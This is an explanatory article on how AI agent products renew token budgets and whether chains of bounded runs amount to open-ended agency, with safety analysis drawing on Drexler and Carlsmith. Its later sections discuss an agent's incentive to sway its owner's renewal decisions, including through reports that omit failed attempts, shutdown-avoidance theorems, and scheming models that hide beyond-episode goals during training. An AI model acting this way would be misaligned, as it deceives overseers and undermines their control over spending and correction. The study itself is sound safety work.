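# Repeated budget renewal for AI agents, and whether a chain of bounded runs is open-ended agency

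## Budgets, renewals and tasks that have no natural end

Repeated budget renewal is the practice of giving an AI agent a limited amount of computation, money or time for a task, and granting more for the same task each time it runs out. Here, an AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools that let it read files, run programs or search the web. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes an agent, which pursues a goal, from an ordinary software process, which executes a program. An agent works out its steps as it goes instead of following steps set before it starts, and nobody knows beforehand how many there will be.

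Budget renewal hardly matters for many jobs, because they have a natural end. An agent asked to fix a bug, for example, has nothing left to do once the bug is fixed and the tests pass. Renewal becomes an issue when a job has no such endpoint.

### Where the end of a task comes from

OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* is a guide to a feature that keeps its coding agent, Codex, working towards one objective over many turns. It contrasts the instruction "improve performance" with a more specific one, which is to bring a web shop's 95th-percentile checkout delay (the time within which 95 of every 100 requests finish) below 120 milliseconds on a benchmark while the correctness tests keep passing. Under the specific instruction, the work is unfinished if the delay falls from 180 milliseconds to 135, but finished if it reaches 119 with the tests passing. "Improve performance" doesn't specify a result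 at which the work is finished. OpenAI advises users not to set a goal when the finish line is vague.

Checkout time has a minimum above zero, but the agent doesn't know what it is. After five failed attempts to speed things up, the benchmark output looks the same whether no improvement remains or the sixth idea is a good one. A numerical target doesn't help if someone sets it below that minimum. Some tasks also last because conditions keep changing. A shop that adds features every month can slow its own checkout every month, so the job of keeping it fast continues for as long as the shop operates.

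An agent left alone with such a task keeps spending. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, a guide for developers who build on Anthropic's models, gives everyday examples: a research task drifts into another hundred web pages, or a coding loop retries an unreliable test until morning, and the owner finds out from the invoice. *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows*, design advice from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends writing down four things before the agent starts: a criterion of success, a limit on tokens, a limit on duration, and the conditions under which continuing is pointless. An instruction to keep lowering a delay inherently has no criterion of success, and pointlessness is hard to recognise for the reason just given, which leaves the token and time limits that somebody picks.

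That number depends on how much money the owner is willing to spend or how long they are willing to wait. Using the millionth token doesn't change the checkout. OpenAI likewise says of Codex that reaching a budget limit is different from completing the objective. The task may still be unfinished when the budget runs out, so the obvious next step is to consider granting another.

### One objective, a million tokens at a time

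Suppose the owner of a web shop tells an agent to keep lowering the checkout delay, and gives it a budget of one million tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. The count in Anthropic's *Task budgets* includes the model's reasoning, tool calls and tool results as well as its replies, so a long benchmark log uses up part of the budget, just as new code does.

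The agent works in a cycle called the *agent loop*. In Anthropic's description of its own coding agent, the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results, and repeats this until the task is complete. The shop's agent might run the benchmark in one pass, open the file that computes shipping costs in the next, and later replace forty database queries with a single query. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, noted that a Codex agent with a goal keeps looping until it judges the goal complete or exhausts its token budget. Unless the shop's agent decides for itself that the checkout is fast enough, only the budget will stop it.

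How firmly a budget stops an agent depends on whether software outside the model enforces it. A *hard cap* is enforced this way. The session budget that Avilla describes is a hard cap. The platform adds up the cost as the agent works, pauses the session when the total reaches the maximum, and lets the developer raise, lower or remove the cap. Docker's *Budget* describes a similar cap, set in money, tokens or working time, for agents that run on Docker's software, though by default they have no budget. An *advisory budget* is a figure that the model knows about but nothing enforces. Anthropic's task budgets work this way. The model sees a running countdown and uses it to decide what to do first and when to wrap up, but OpenRouter's *TaskBudget* states that the countdown is not a hard cap. A developer can use both kinds of budget at once.

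Even a hard cap has gaps. If the shop's agent hands part of the job to other agents, the cap holds only if their usage counts against it. AWS warns that a ceiling the helpers don't inherit fails at the first delegation. A token cap also limits consumption but not effects, since an agent can delete a customer database using very few tokens.

An *episode* is the work done under one budget, from its start until the budget is used up or the agent stops. Suppose the first episode cuts the delay from 180 milliseconds to 135. When a budget runs out, OpenAI wants Codex to stop substantive work, summarise progress and blockers, and name the next useful step. The shop's agent might write that the database queries are in order and that storing shipping rates in memory looks promising. The owner reads this and grants another million tokens for the same objective. Her grant is a *renewal*, and the point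 at which she, or a program in her place, grants or refuses it is the *renewal decision*. Moving from one step to the next within an episode is not a renewal, because the agent receives no new allowance.

The second episode inherits the objective, the rewritten code, the agent's notes and its permission to change the shop's software from the first. All of this is *carry-over*, which current practice encourages. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* has the agent follow a written plan and continuously update a documentation file, and AWS recommends saving the agent's state at each checkpoint so that it can resume from there.

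A series of episodes joined by renewals is a *chain*. After *n* renewals, the owner has granted *n* + 1 budgets of one million tokens each. There is no limit on *n*, even though each budget is limited. Suppose the second episode brings the delay to 121 milliseconds, the third to 116 and the fourth to 114. These figures are invented, but in this sort of work it is plausible that each report would show some improvement, though less than the one before.

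### Drexler's bounded services

An older debate about advanced AI sharpens the question of whether limits on the parts imply any limit on the whole. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, that very capable AI need not be one agent with sweeping goals. It could consist of services, which are typically optimised to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His standard example is machine translation, in which a system receives a sentence and returns it in another language. Knowing more chemistry or history would make the system a better translator without giving it any aim beyond translating the sentence.

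Drexler contrasted this with agents whose goals have indefinite scope and duration. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that a wide range of final goals would lead a capable agent to the same intermediate ones: to preserve itself, keep its goals intact, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. Drexler accepted the argument but disputed how widely it applies. Pursuing these intermediate goals takes effort now and helps only later. A system whose task ends in ten minutes would waste that effort, so developers who optimise for efficiency will tend to remove the behaviour. This reasoning holds however intelligent the system is, because the end of the task is what makes seeking power pointless, and a renewal postpones that end.

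Drexler meant his services to handle large problems too. Critics of powerful AI had used "cure cancer" as an example of an objective that nobody could safely give a superintelligent agent, which might steal resources or kidnap test subjects to achieve it. He replied that biomedical research consists of many tasks, including developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, allocating funds, managing projects and reviewing rival proposals. Different systems could do each of these while physicians, regulators and legislatures kept their roles. He also divided coordination into bounded tasks: consulting users, configuring systems, supplying them with resources and monitoring quality. Many of the services would be agents. In a 2018 talk that shares its title with his report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described them as agents with bounded tasks and bounded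 goals, with the highest levels of planning set up to offer options to human decision makers. Work on a problem can then last for decades without any single system having a plan that long. People and their institutions keep the long-term aim, and Drexler acknowledged in the report that they may pursue resources and power as aggressively as any imagined machine.

The checkout chain only partly fits this picture. An episode clearly has bounded resources, and so more or less bounded time. Its result is less clearly bounded, since "as low as you can get it" doesn't specify one. The owner could fix that by asking for the fastest version the agent has found when the tokens run out. A larger difference is that cancer research, in Drexler's account, divides into different jobs with different products, while the shop's task repeats the same job, each time with the notes from the last. Deciding whether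 that difference matters requires formal argument about goals and memory. Drexler didn't claim that his definition alone could settle it. He wrote that combinations of services could implement the behaviour of a unitary agent, that such behaviour might also emerge unintended, and that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

### What a person approves

In Drexler's scheme, people keep control of the long-term goal by choosing among options. In a chain of bounded runs, the corresponding safeguard is the person who approves each renewal. But people use "human approval" to describe acts that have little in common.

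Approval of an action applies to a single step. When the agent is about to run a command that alters the live database, the software pauses it and shows the command to the owner, who approves or rejects it. If she rejects it, the loop continues, and the agent keeps using its budget as it looks for another way to speed up the checkout.

Users can approve an agent's plan before work begins. Codex, for example, has a planning mode that breaks a larger task into steps for the user to review. If the plan involves rewriting the payment module, the user might ask for something less drastic. That would change how the agent pursues the objective, but not the objective itself.

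When the owner considers a renewal, she decides whether any more work will be done at all. She has a record of what the agent accomplished with the last million tokens and some forecast of what it would accomplish with the next million. If she refuses, the chain ends. Foster points out that terminating an agent can throw away learned strategies, knowledge of the context and plans in progress. Foster also thinks that an agent close to exhausting its budget should ideally simplify its approach or negotiate for more resources, so the renewal request may come from the agent itself.

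One meeting can combine these decisions. AWS proposes checkpoints at which someone decides whether to continue, modify or terminate the run, and choosing to modify it is a decision about the plan. But the decisions can also happen separately. An owner could approve four hundred database commands in a week without anyone asking her whether the checkout is now fast enough, or she could let every command run unseen and still examine each renewal closely. Figures on how often people approve an agent's commands are therefore only indirect evidence about how they would treat its requests for more budget.

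### Two questions about the chain

Is a chain of episodes an open-ended agent even if each episode has a limit? Does approval at each renewal keep the limits effective?

Open-ended agency here requires a goal with no fixed end and plans that extend beyond any single budget. The shop's objective provides the goal, but whether there are such plans depends on how the agent behaves. If it takes the payment code apart in the third episode and leaves the checkout slower than before, because it counts on a fourth episode to put the code back together, its planning spans the chain. If each episode only tries to get the most out of its own million tokens, the long-term aim belongs to the owner, as it would if the owner hired a new contractor each time. The closing summary that OpenAI asks Codex to write, which includes a useful next step, is weak evidence either way. That step lies beyond the current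 budget, but the agent writes it on instruction, for a person to take up or ignore.

A limit is real if the approver would refuse renewal after some outcomes of an episode, and if the work would stop when she refused. An approver who would renew after any report has set the pace of spending but has not limited it. When an approver does refuse but the budget is only advisory, the work stops only if the agent complies.

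An agent's objective can be open-ended even if its budget is limited, and it can have an end even if the budget is always renewed. Suppose an agent plans five episodes ahead, towards an objective with no end. After the fourth episode, its owner sees that a million tokens saved only two milliseconds, and she refuses to renew the budget. The hard cap holds and the chain ends, though the objective was still open-ended. Now suppose an agent is instructed to get below 120 milliseconds, and its owner approves every request unread. Her approval limits nothing, but the agent stops in the third episode, at 116 milliseconds, because it has reached its target. The difficult case is an agent with an open-ended objective and an owner who never refuses. The million-token budget then determines only how often the agent has to request more, and the total has no limit.

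## How current agent software renews a budget

How the owner of the web shop grants her agent another million tokens depends on the software. One product requires her to set up the objective again, while another gives the agent a fresh budget whenever she sends a new message, even a single word. For each product, it is worth finding out who can renew the budget, what carries over into the next episode, what happens if nobody acts, and whether anything limits the total.

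### How Codex stores an objective

In Codex, the owner types `/goal` followed by the outcome she wants. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, a page of the Codex manual, this text is both the starting prompt and the test of whether the work is finished. Codex stores it with the *thread*, a single session with all its prompts, model outputs and tool calls. OpenAI chose the thread over the agent's global memory to keep the objective with the files Codex has read, the commands it has run and the changes it has made.

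Codex also stores the goal's state, its budget if it has one, and a running count of the tokens and time used. *Codex /goal Implementation*, an unofficial account by the developer erbanku, describes a database table that holds one goal per thread, with an optional token budget. OpenAI released the feature as an experiment at the end of April 2026. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists it as on by default from version 0.133.0, dated 21 May, and advertises work on one objective "for hours or even days".

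Codex keeps this record outside the model's working text, so the goal survives closing the terminal or restarting the computer. In *Goal Mode*, Vaughan (2026) imagines a user who starts a migration on Monday, reviews it on Tuesday morning and clears the goal on Wednesday.

OpenAI lists four states for a Codex goal: active, paused, complete and budget-limited. Shi, a developer who read the source code, adds two more in *Codex Source Dive (II)*. A goal is blocked when the agent can't get further without help, and usage-limited when the whole account has reached its allowance. Codex continues working on its own only while the goal is active.

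### When Codex continues by itself

A Codex agent works in turns, each of which can include many tool calls. After an ordinary turn it waits for the user. If a goal is active, the software checks whether it may start another turn without her. In Shi's simplified version of the code, the checks run in this order:

1. The thread must be idle.
2. No message from the user may be waiting. If there is one, it goes first.
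3. The goal must be active.
4. Codex must not be in its planning mode.
5. The goal must be within its token budget and the account within its usage limit.
6. The last automatic turn must have done some work. If the agent only talked and called no tool, the software doesn't start another.

If the goal passes all six, the software writes the next prompt itself. Willison traced the feature mainly to two prompt files, one for continuing and one for when the budget is reached, which the software adds at the end of a turn. The continuation prompt restates the objective and has the agent compare it with test results, benchmark output or other evidence before calling the goal complete.

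Every turn draws on the same budget, so these continuations aren't renewals, but they can go on for a long time with nobody watching. Vaughan reports a 14-hour session on a device driver in which Codex made more than 1,000 consecutive tool calls without intervention. If the shop's owner sets no budget, the fifth check applies only her account's usage limit, so the agent will keep going if she does nothing.

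### What happens at the budget limit

Codex updates its count after each tool call. When the count reaches the budget, Codex inserts an instruction to stop and write a closing summary, and marks the goal as budget-limited rather than complete.

Vaughan calls this budget advisory because it triggers a wrap-up instead of killing the session. A fast model can overshoot before the wrap-up instruction arrives, and there is no cap on the bill for a single goal. That description is fair within a turn, but Codex enforces the budget between turns through the fifth check, which the model can't waive. How far the agent can overshoot therefore depends on how much it can spend in one turn, which could be a lot if it reads several long benchmark logs before it stops.

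The agent can't extend the budget itself. OpenAI lets the model start a goal and mark a goal complete when the evidence supports that. The user or the system controls when a goal is paused, resumed, cleared or marked budget-limited. Vaughan adds that the model can create a goal only when none exists. Because each thread has one goal, this probably also stops the agent from replacing an exhausted goal with a new one while the old record exists. The agent can ask for another 500,000 tokens in its closing summary, but someone else has to grant them.

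OpenAI's documentation doesn't fully explain how an owner renews a goal's budget. It gives `/goal resume` as the command for a paused goal but lists no equivalent for a budget-limited one. An earlier guide, *Codex CLI /goal* (Vaughan, 2026), has a diagram that shows budget-limited as an end state, where the agent writes its summary and no arrow leads back to work. With the documented commands, the owner can still clear the old goal and set the same text again in the same thread, where the agent still has its history. She can also send an ordinary prompt, since OpenAI lets users continue any thread that way. Both options require a deliberate act, and if she does nothing, the goal stays budget-limited.

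The rule for paused goals is clearer. Since version 0.129.0, released in May 2026, a paused goal stays paused when the user reopens the session, unless she opts back in. erbanku's undated description says that Codex reactivates paused goals automatically, which was presumably the earlier behaviour. Under the old rule, an owner who reopened a session to ask an unrelated question could have restarted an expensive goal. Vaughan points out that the new rule prevents this.

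Reopening a session can also affect the token count. OpenAI's changelog for version 0.135.0, released on 28 May, includes a fix that restores a goal's accounting after a thread resumes. If the count is lost when a session reopens, the agent may be able to use more tokens on a goal than it was granted.

Much of a thread's content carries over, but some can be lost. When a thread grows longer than the model can take in at once, Codex *compacts* it by replacing older material with a summary. Vaughan describes a reported bug in which continuation prompts disappear after compaction and the agent loses track of the original objective. Vaughan also notes that Codex keeps no separate log of what the agent attempted for a goal and what succeeded. An owner deciding whether to grant more tokens must either trust the agent's summary or read the thread.

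### A fresh budget for the word "Continue."

Anthropic's task budgets work differently, because there is no stored goal. The developer attaches a number of tokens to a request, at least 20,000, and the model sees a countdown. The budget covers one turn, which Anthropic defines as everything the model does in response to one user message that carries no tool results. (A turn in this sense can include many requests, because the developer's program has to run each command and send back the output.)

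Anthropic gives the example of an agent that audits a code repository with a budget of 100,000 tokens. In the first request, the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a command. The program returns 2,800 tokens of output, and the model writes another 4,000. The third request adds 1,200 tokens of search results, and the model writes a 6,000-token report. The countdown falls to about 95,000, then 88,200, then 81,000. The program resends the whole conversation with each request, but each token counts against the budget only once.

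Suppose the budget had run out halfway through the audit and the developer had replied "Continue," the word Anthropic uses in its own example. That message carries no tool results, so it starts a new turn with a fresh budget. If the program instead sends back a tool result along with a new instruction, such as to check one more file, the old turn continues under the old budget. Renewal therefore depends on whether the message contains tool results, not on whether the owner has changed the job.

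Currently, the budget doesn't quite renew in full. Anthropic notes that the countdown still includes earlier turns while they remain in the context, so after "Continue." the model may see a remaining budget below the full 100,000 tokens. The earlier tokens drop out of the count when Anthropic's servers compact the conversation.

A developer can also extend a budget during a task by putting a larger number in the next request. Neither method requires a person, since a program can send the message or change the number. The model controls neither. If neither a person nor a program sends anything after the turn ends, the work stops.

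### 45,000 tokens out of 128,000

Compaction can renew a task budget by accident. If Anthropic's servers compact the conversation during a turn, the tokens already spent in that turn still count. If the developer's own program compacts it, the server receives a shorter conversation and has no record of the tokens used in the missing part, so the program has to report the balance in a field called `remaining`.

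In Anthropic's example, the budget is 128,000 tokens and the agent has spent 45,000 of them on messages that the program then removes. The correct value is

128,000 − 45,000 = 83,000,

and the countdown continues from there. If the program leaves the field out, the value defaults to the full budget and the countdown returns to 128,000. The agent can then spend 45,000 + 128,000 = 173,000 tokens in a single turn, about 35 per cent more than the developer chose, while the countdown never shows an overrun.

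The error grows with each compaction. Suppose the program removes old messages after every 45,000 tokens. The summaries that replace them count too, but they are small enough to ignore here. If the program reports the balance correctly, the agent has 83,000 tokens left after the first compaction and 38,000 after the second, so it runs out before the third. If the program never reports the balance, the countdown falls from 128,000 to 83,000, jumps back up and falls again. After ten compactions, the agent has used 450,000 tokens, but the countdown has never dropped below 83,000. Compaction can therefore renew the budget without limit, even though nobody decides to renew it.

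Developers can also make the opposite mistake and count the same tokens twice. Anthropic warns them not to reduce `remaining` on every request, because the server already counts whatever is still in the conversation.

Even a correct countdown is only advisory, and Claude may exceed it if stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing. Anthropic therefore suggests combining it with `max_tokens`, a hard limit on the length of a single response. In its sample code, the task budget is 64,000 tokens for the whole turn and `max_tokens` is 128,000 for each request, so one response could reach twice the budget before the software cut it off. Because a turn can contain any number of requests, limiting each response does not limit the total tokens used in a turn or a series of turns.

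### Caps that end a run with an error

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doesn't support task budgets. Developers who build on it with Anthropic's Agent SDK can instead cap the number of rounds of tool use or the cost in dollars. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, neither cap applies unless the developer sets it. When a run reaches a cap, it ends with an error that includes the session's identifier and usually the cost so far.

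Helper agents' spending counts towards the dollar cap. Once the total reaches the cap, the main agent can't start new helpers, and the software stops any still working in the background. This closes the delegation gap AWS warned about.

The developer renews the budget by resuming the session with its identifier. The new episode starts with the full context, including the files the agent read, its analysis and its actions. Anthropic's sample program sets a limit of 30 rounds and, when it reaches that limit, prints a message suggesting that the user resume the session. A comment in the code recommends doing so with a higher limit. If nobody resumes the session, the work stops.

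Programs that let users send messages while the agent works are an exception. If a message is still waiting when the agent reaches its limit on rounds, the software starts a new turn for that message and restarts the count. Suppose the shop's owner types "also look at the shipping page" while the agent is on round 28 of 30. Her message can give the agent another 30 rounds, even though she didn't know the limit was close and had no result to judge when she wrote it.

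An unofficial tool offers Claude users something closer to Codex's goals. Its guide, Nuko Nova Dynamics' *Run a goal under budget*, gives an example of a goal that has used up its budget. The agent was rewriting a program's login code under a cap of three million tokens. It used 2,941,820 itself, and its helpers used the other 58,180. The tool also limited the agent to 150 automatic continuations, of which it had used 138, at an average of about 21,700 tokens each.

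The guide gives the user three options. She can read the transcript to check whether the model is repeating the same steps, has misread the task or has the wrong objective. She can direct the remaining work herself. Or, if she trusts the progress so far, she can abandon the goal and start a new one with a higher cap. The advice to check for a wrong objective is unusual because it treats the end of a budget as a reason to reconsider the job itself. Abandoning the goal probably resets both counters to zero, in which case neither the three million tokens nor the 150 continuations would limit the chain.

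Raising a cap makes the total budget easier to see than restarting the count does. The managed sessions that Avilla described let the developer raise the cap. An owner who raises it from $10 to $20, and later to $30, sees the total approved for the whole chain at each step. An owner who starts three goals at $10 each approves the same total but sees only $10 each time.

### Loops that renew without a person

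The Agent SDK stops work at the cap unless someone acts. A developer can write a few lines of code to catch the error and resume the session. Many developers don't wait for a cap at all.

The best-known method is the *Ralph loop*, which the developer Geoffrey Huntley popularised in 2025. In its basic form, it is a one-line script that gives a coding agent a file of instructions, waits for the agent to exit, and starts it again with the same file. Each run begins with an empty context, so only the instructions and whatever earlier runs left on disk, such as code and notes, carry over. The script never examines the results, so the chance of renewal is 1 until somebody stops the process or the account runs out of money.

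Willison describes Codex's goals feature as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop, and Vaughan uses the same name for the cycle in which Codex plans, acts, tests and reviews. The two are similar, but Codex keeps one thread and one budget across its turns and checks whether the objective has been met. The basic Ralph script starts every run with a new context and a new budget, and it has no representation of the objective.

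In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini used a basic loop for a large project, setting a team of Claude agents to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Each agent's loop opened a new session when the last one ended. The new session had no memory of the earlier ones, so the agent had to work out where the project stood from the shared code, the tests and the written notes. Any continuity in the work came from these files and from Carlini, who designed the loop and the tests. Nobody approved the individual sessions.

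Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, used a model to decide on renewal in its long-running system of early 2026. Planner agents create tasks, worker agents carry them out, and a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. If it continues, the next cycle starts fresh. The judge can refuse to renew, which a script can't do, but like a human approver, it limits the chain only if some results would actually lead it to stop. An objective such as "improve performance" gives the judge as little basis for stopping as it gives the shop's owner.

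Approving work in batches is older than any of these products. Auto-GPT, an open-source program from 2023, was one of the first to run a language model in a loop towards a goal. By default it showed the user each command it proposed and waited for approval. She could type "y" to authorise that command or "y -N" to authorise the next N, and a continuous mode ran commands without asking. A job of 400 commands takes 400 decisions if she authorises them one at a time, and eight if she authorises 50 at a time. But when she typed "y -50", she had seen only the first of the 50 commands, because the program hadn't chosen the others yet. In effect she was granting a budget of 50 steps, and at the next prompt she decided whether to renew it.

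### The designs compared

None of these designs gives the working agent a documented way to extend its own budget. They differ most in whether they stop or continue when nobody acts. None sets a cumulative cap (a limit on the whole chain that renewals can't raise), although account limits and the owner's available money still constrain it. Product documents show what a renewal does, but not how often owners refuse one.

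| Software | Who can renew | What carries over | If nobody acts | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex goal with a budget | The user, by setting a new goal or sending a prompt | The thread, in compacted form if it is long | Work stops after the wrap-up | None per objective; account limits apply |
| Codex goal without a budget | No renewal needed | The thread | Work continues until the goal is complete, blocked or usage-limited | Account limits only |
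| Claude task budget | Any person or program that sends a new user message | Whatever conversation the program sends | Work stops when the turn ends | None; `max_tokens` limits each response |
| Claude Agent SDK cap | The developer or the developer's program | The session's full context | Work stops with an error, unless a message is waiting at the limit on rounds | None by default |
| Basic Ralph loop | The script | Instructions and files | Work continues | None, unless the script counts its runs |
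| Loop with a judge, as at Cursor | The judge model | Code and files | The judge decides | None, unless the operator adds one |
| Auto-GPT with "y -N" | The user | The same run | The program waits after N steps | None |

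## When a chain of episodes is equivalent to one long run

Another million tokens lets the agent keep working on the checkout, but doesn't by itself make the agent plan for those tokens in advance. Whether it plans ahead depends on what it is trying to achieve and how likely it thinks the next renewal is.

### The renewal probability as a discount factor

Let each episode produce a benefit of *r*, and let the owner renew after each one with the same probability *p*, the renewal probability. Take an agent that values what it achieves in later episodes as much as what it achieves now. Call the total it can expect, from the start of any episode onwards, *V*. The episode in progress contributes *r*. With probability *p* another follows, and at its start the agent's prospects are the same as before, so it is worth *V* again:

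*V* = *r* + *pV*, which gives *V* = *r*/(1 − *p*).

Adding up the episodes one by one gives the same total. The next episode contributes *pr*, the one after that *p*²*r*, and so on, because each episode happens only if the owner approves every renewal before it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, uses the same arithmetic when it multiplies a reward by a fixed fraction, the *discount factor*, for each step of delay. For an agent that plans ahead, a constant chance of refusal therefore has the same effect as a discount factor of *p* per episode.

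An agent whose objective ends with the episode has *V* = *r*, whatever *p* is. Even if its owner renewed its budget a thousand times, the agent would have no reason to use any resources in one episode to benefit the next.

The table gives the expected length of a chain, 1/(1 − *p*), for several values of *p*. It also shows what an agent that values later episodes would gain from an investment that loses 10 in the current episode and returns 1 in each later one. The values 0.97 and 0.61 are rates at which people approved agents' actions and plans, not renewals, so they are only examples here.

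| Renewal probability | Expected episodes | Expected later episodes | Net gain from the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | −9 |
| 0.61 | 2.6 | 1.6 | −8.4 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| 0.97 | 33.3 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 89 |

In the shop, the investment could be a rewrite of the payment code that leaves the checkout slower at the end of this episode and faster in all the later ones. At 0.97 it returns more than three times its cost. At 0.61 the agent would lose most of what it put in. The switch comes at *p* = 10/11, or about 0.91. (The averages are higher than a typical chain, because a few very long chains pull them up. At 0.97, half of all chains have ended by the 23rd episode.)

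Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles *V*, from 10*r* to 20*r*, so an agent that values later episodes has a reason to influence the owner's renewal decisions. The strength of that reason depends on how long the influence lasts. If the agent can sway only the next decision, and *p* then returns to 0.90, it gains 0.05 × 10*r*, or half an episode's work. If it can raise *p* to 0.95 permanently, it gains ten episodes' work.

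The incentive also grows as *p* approaches 1. A lasting increase from 0.61 to 0.62 adds less than a tenth of an episode to the expected chain, while an increase from 0.97 to 0.98 adds almost 17. Such an agent therefore has the most to gain from reducing refusals when its owner already approves nearly everything. A given increase in her readiness to approve raises *V* by the same amount whether it comes from better work or from reports that leave out the agent's failed attempts.

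A constant *p* is a simplification, because an owner who sees smaller and smaller improvements should become less willing to renew, and an agent that expects this will count on fewer episodes. A known end to the chain has a much larger effect. If the agent knows that it will get at most five episodes, including the current one, it can expect only 3.7 more even at *p* = 0.97, so the investment of 10 would exceed its return.

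A chain of episodes is equivalent to one long run if renewal is certain and the objective and memory carry over intact. Ten episodes of a million tokens then offer the agent the same choices as one run of ten million. If renewal is likely but not certain, the chain is equivalent to a long run that may stop at each million-token mark. But an agent whose objective covers only the current episode does ten separate pieces of work, even if its budget is always renewed.

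Formal work on shutdown also depends on the discount factor. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about an agent in an unfamiliar situation that can shut itself down or move on to other states, including one it can keep returning to. If shutting down is best under any set of learned rewards, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for the recurring state means it is no longer best, provided the agent discounts the future only slightly. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any rewards that fit the training data, and conclude that in some such situations agents will probably avoid shutdown.

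A renewal probability near 1 provides the slight discounting that this theorem needs, but it doesn't establish the theorem's assumption about training, which Thorstad rejects. Models learn general features of situations, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake because it wasn't trained on one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues against related theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues on the grounds that facts about most rearrangements of an agent's values are little evidence of how that agent will behave. A high *p* makes long plans worthwhile for an agent that already values later episodes, but whether a given agent values them is an empirical question.

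### Tests for a real chain

The algebra suggests checking whether the objective carries over, whether memory carries over, whether the agent's current conduct depends on value it expects after the boundary, and how likely a refusal is.

Memory is the easiest to check and the easiest to overrate, because agents with identical notes can have different goals. Suppose the agents in two shops both record in their notes that the payment code is tangled and that rewriting it would lose 10 in the current episode and gain 1 in every later one. The first agent aims for the lowest checkout delay when its million tokens run out. It reads the notes because they help with its current work, and it writes new ones because its instructions require them. It turns down the rewrite whatever the renewal probability *p*. The second agent aims for the fastest checkout over the long run, so it does the rewrite if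 it estimates *p* at 0.97 but not at 0.61.

Deleting the notes doesn't settle whether the chain is equivalent to one long run either, because the rewritten payment code stays on the server. An agent with the long-run objective could still work on that code for the benefit of later episodes, knowing that its successor will remember nothing. The same is possible in the basic Ralph loop, which restarts an agent with an empty context but keeps its files. Notes do make longer plans feasible, since a rewrite in five stages needs some record of which stages are done.

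An agent's objective is hard to infer from its instructions, because the same text can pass from episode to episode while the agent treats it each time as a request for the best result the current budget allows. "Keep lowering the checkout delay" could mean that, or it could set a goal that spans episodes. Testing the agent's behaviour is more informative. An experimenter could give the same agent identical notes and objectives, tell it in some trials that renewal has a 97 per cent chance and in others 61 per cent, and offer it the rewrite each time. An agent that chooses the rewrite only at the higher figure is planning beyond the current episode. If the figure makes no difference, the evidence is weaker, since the agent may have ignored or disbelieved the stated odds.

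The owner's refusal is the only item on the list outside the agent. If she is certain to refuse, an agent with an open-ended objective has the same *V* as one whose objective ends with the episode, and it has no motive to invest. An agent can therefore act within bounds either because of its own objective or because the owner will refuse. If its objective is open-ended, it will do so only as long as it believes she will refuse.

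### The unit that training rewards

Setting a budget may not give an owner the *V* = *r* they want, because a budget only limits the supply of tokens. The agent's objective comes from its training and instructions, and training may have used a different unit of time.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is the unit that seems natural to people, such as one game, one conversation or one million-token budget. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training actually pressures the model to get good results. A developer can easily assume that the two are the same.

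Suppose a developer trains an agent on chains of five episodes and gives a single reward at the end, based on the final checkout delay. A rewrite in the second episode that reduces the delay in the fourth raises the reward, so training strengthens the tendency to do work in one episode that helps a later one. The incentivized episode is therefore the whole chain, even though the log shows five episodes. If the developer instead scores each episode only on its own results, the same rewrite lowers the second episode's reward and training discourages it. Even then, the developer could reintroduce a longer horizon by training several versions and keeping the one with the fastest checkout after fifty episodes.

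Language models add a further complication, because the model's own output determines when a response ends. In classic reinforcement learning, the environment usually ends an episode, for example when the agent reaches a goal, fails or runs out of steps. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that a language model's training episode ends when the model produces a special token to close its response, at which point the developer can assign a reward. The model therefore partly learns how long an episode lasts, and developers can train it towards a budget. ThinkPrune gives zero reward to any response over a token limit and lowers that limit each round. LCPO puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it. Both methods teach a model to finish within a budget, but they teach it nothing about the value of a further budget.

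The shop's owner can see that her agent's budgets are a million tokens each, but she can't see whether it learned from rewards that covered ten thousand tokens or ten million.

A model can also have goals about things that training never rewarded. Carlsmith calls a goal that concerns what happens after the incentivized episode a *beyond-episode goal*, and distinguishes two ways one could arise. A model trained to lower checkout delays might come to favour fast checkouts regardless of when they happen. Training would put little pressure on the model to limit the goal to the episode if it got good scores without that limit. Alternatively, training might favour a beyond-episode goal because of the behaviour it produces. A model with the goal of gaining influence later may perform well in training as a way to get it, and training then leaves the goal in place.

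One possible remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer looks for situations where a beyond-episode goal would lead the model to give up reward now, such as the payment rewrite, and penalises the model for doing so. This should work on a model that naively favours fast checkouts, but it would be much less reliable on one that understands the training process and deliberately turns down the rewrite until training is over.

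### Drexler's argument and its critics

Two of Drexler's claims affect how much an owner should worry about this. The first is that reinforcement-learning systems don't seek their rewards and need not produce agents, and that open-ended learning can build skills which then serve bounded tasks. On this view, rewards that covered fifty episodes could make an agent better at performance work without making it seek a fifty-first. The second is that a system composed of rational agents need not maximise any overall utility function. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019), a critique written after several conversations with Drexler, summarises the reasons as being that each service focuses on its current episode and that the agents in a system can compete with and criticise one another.

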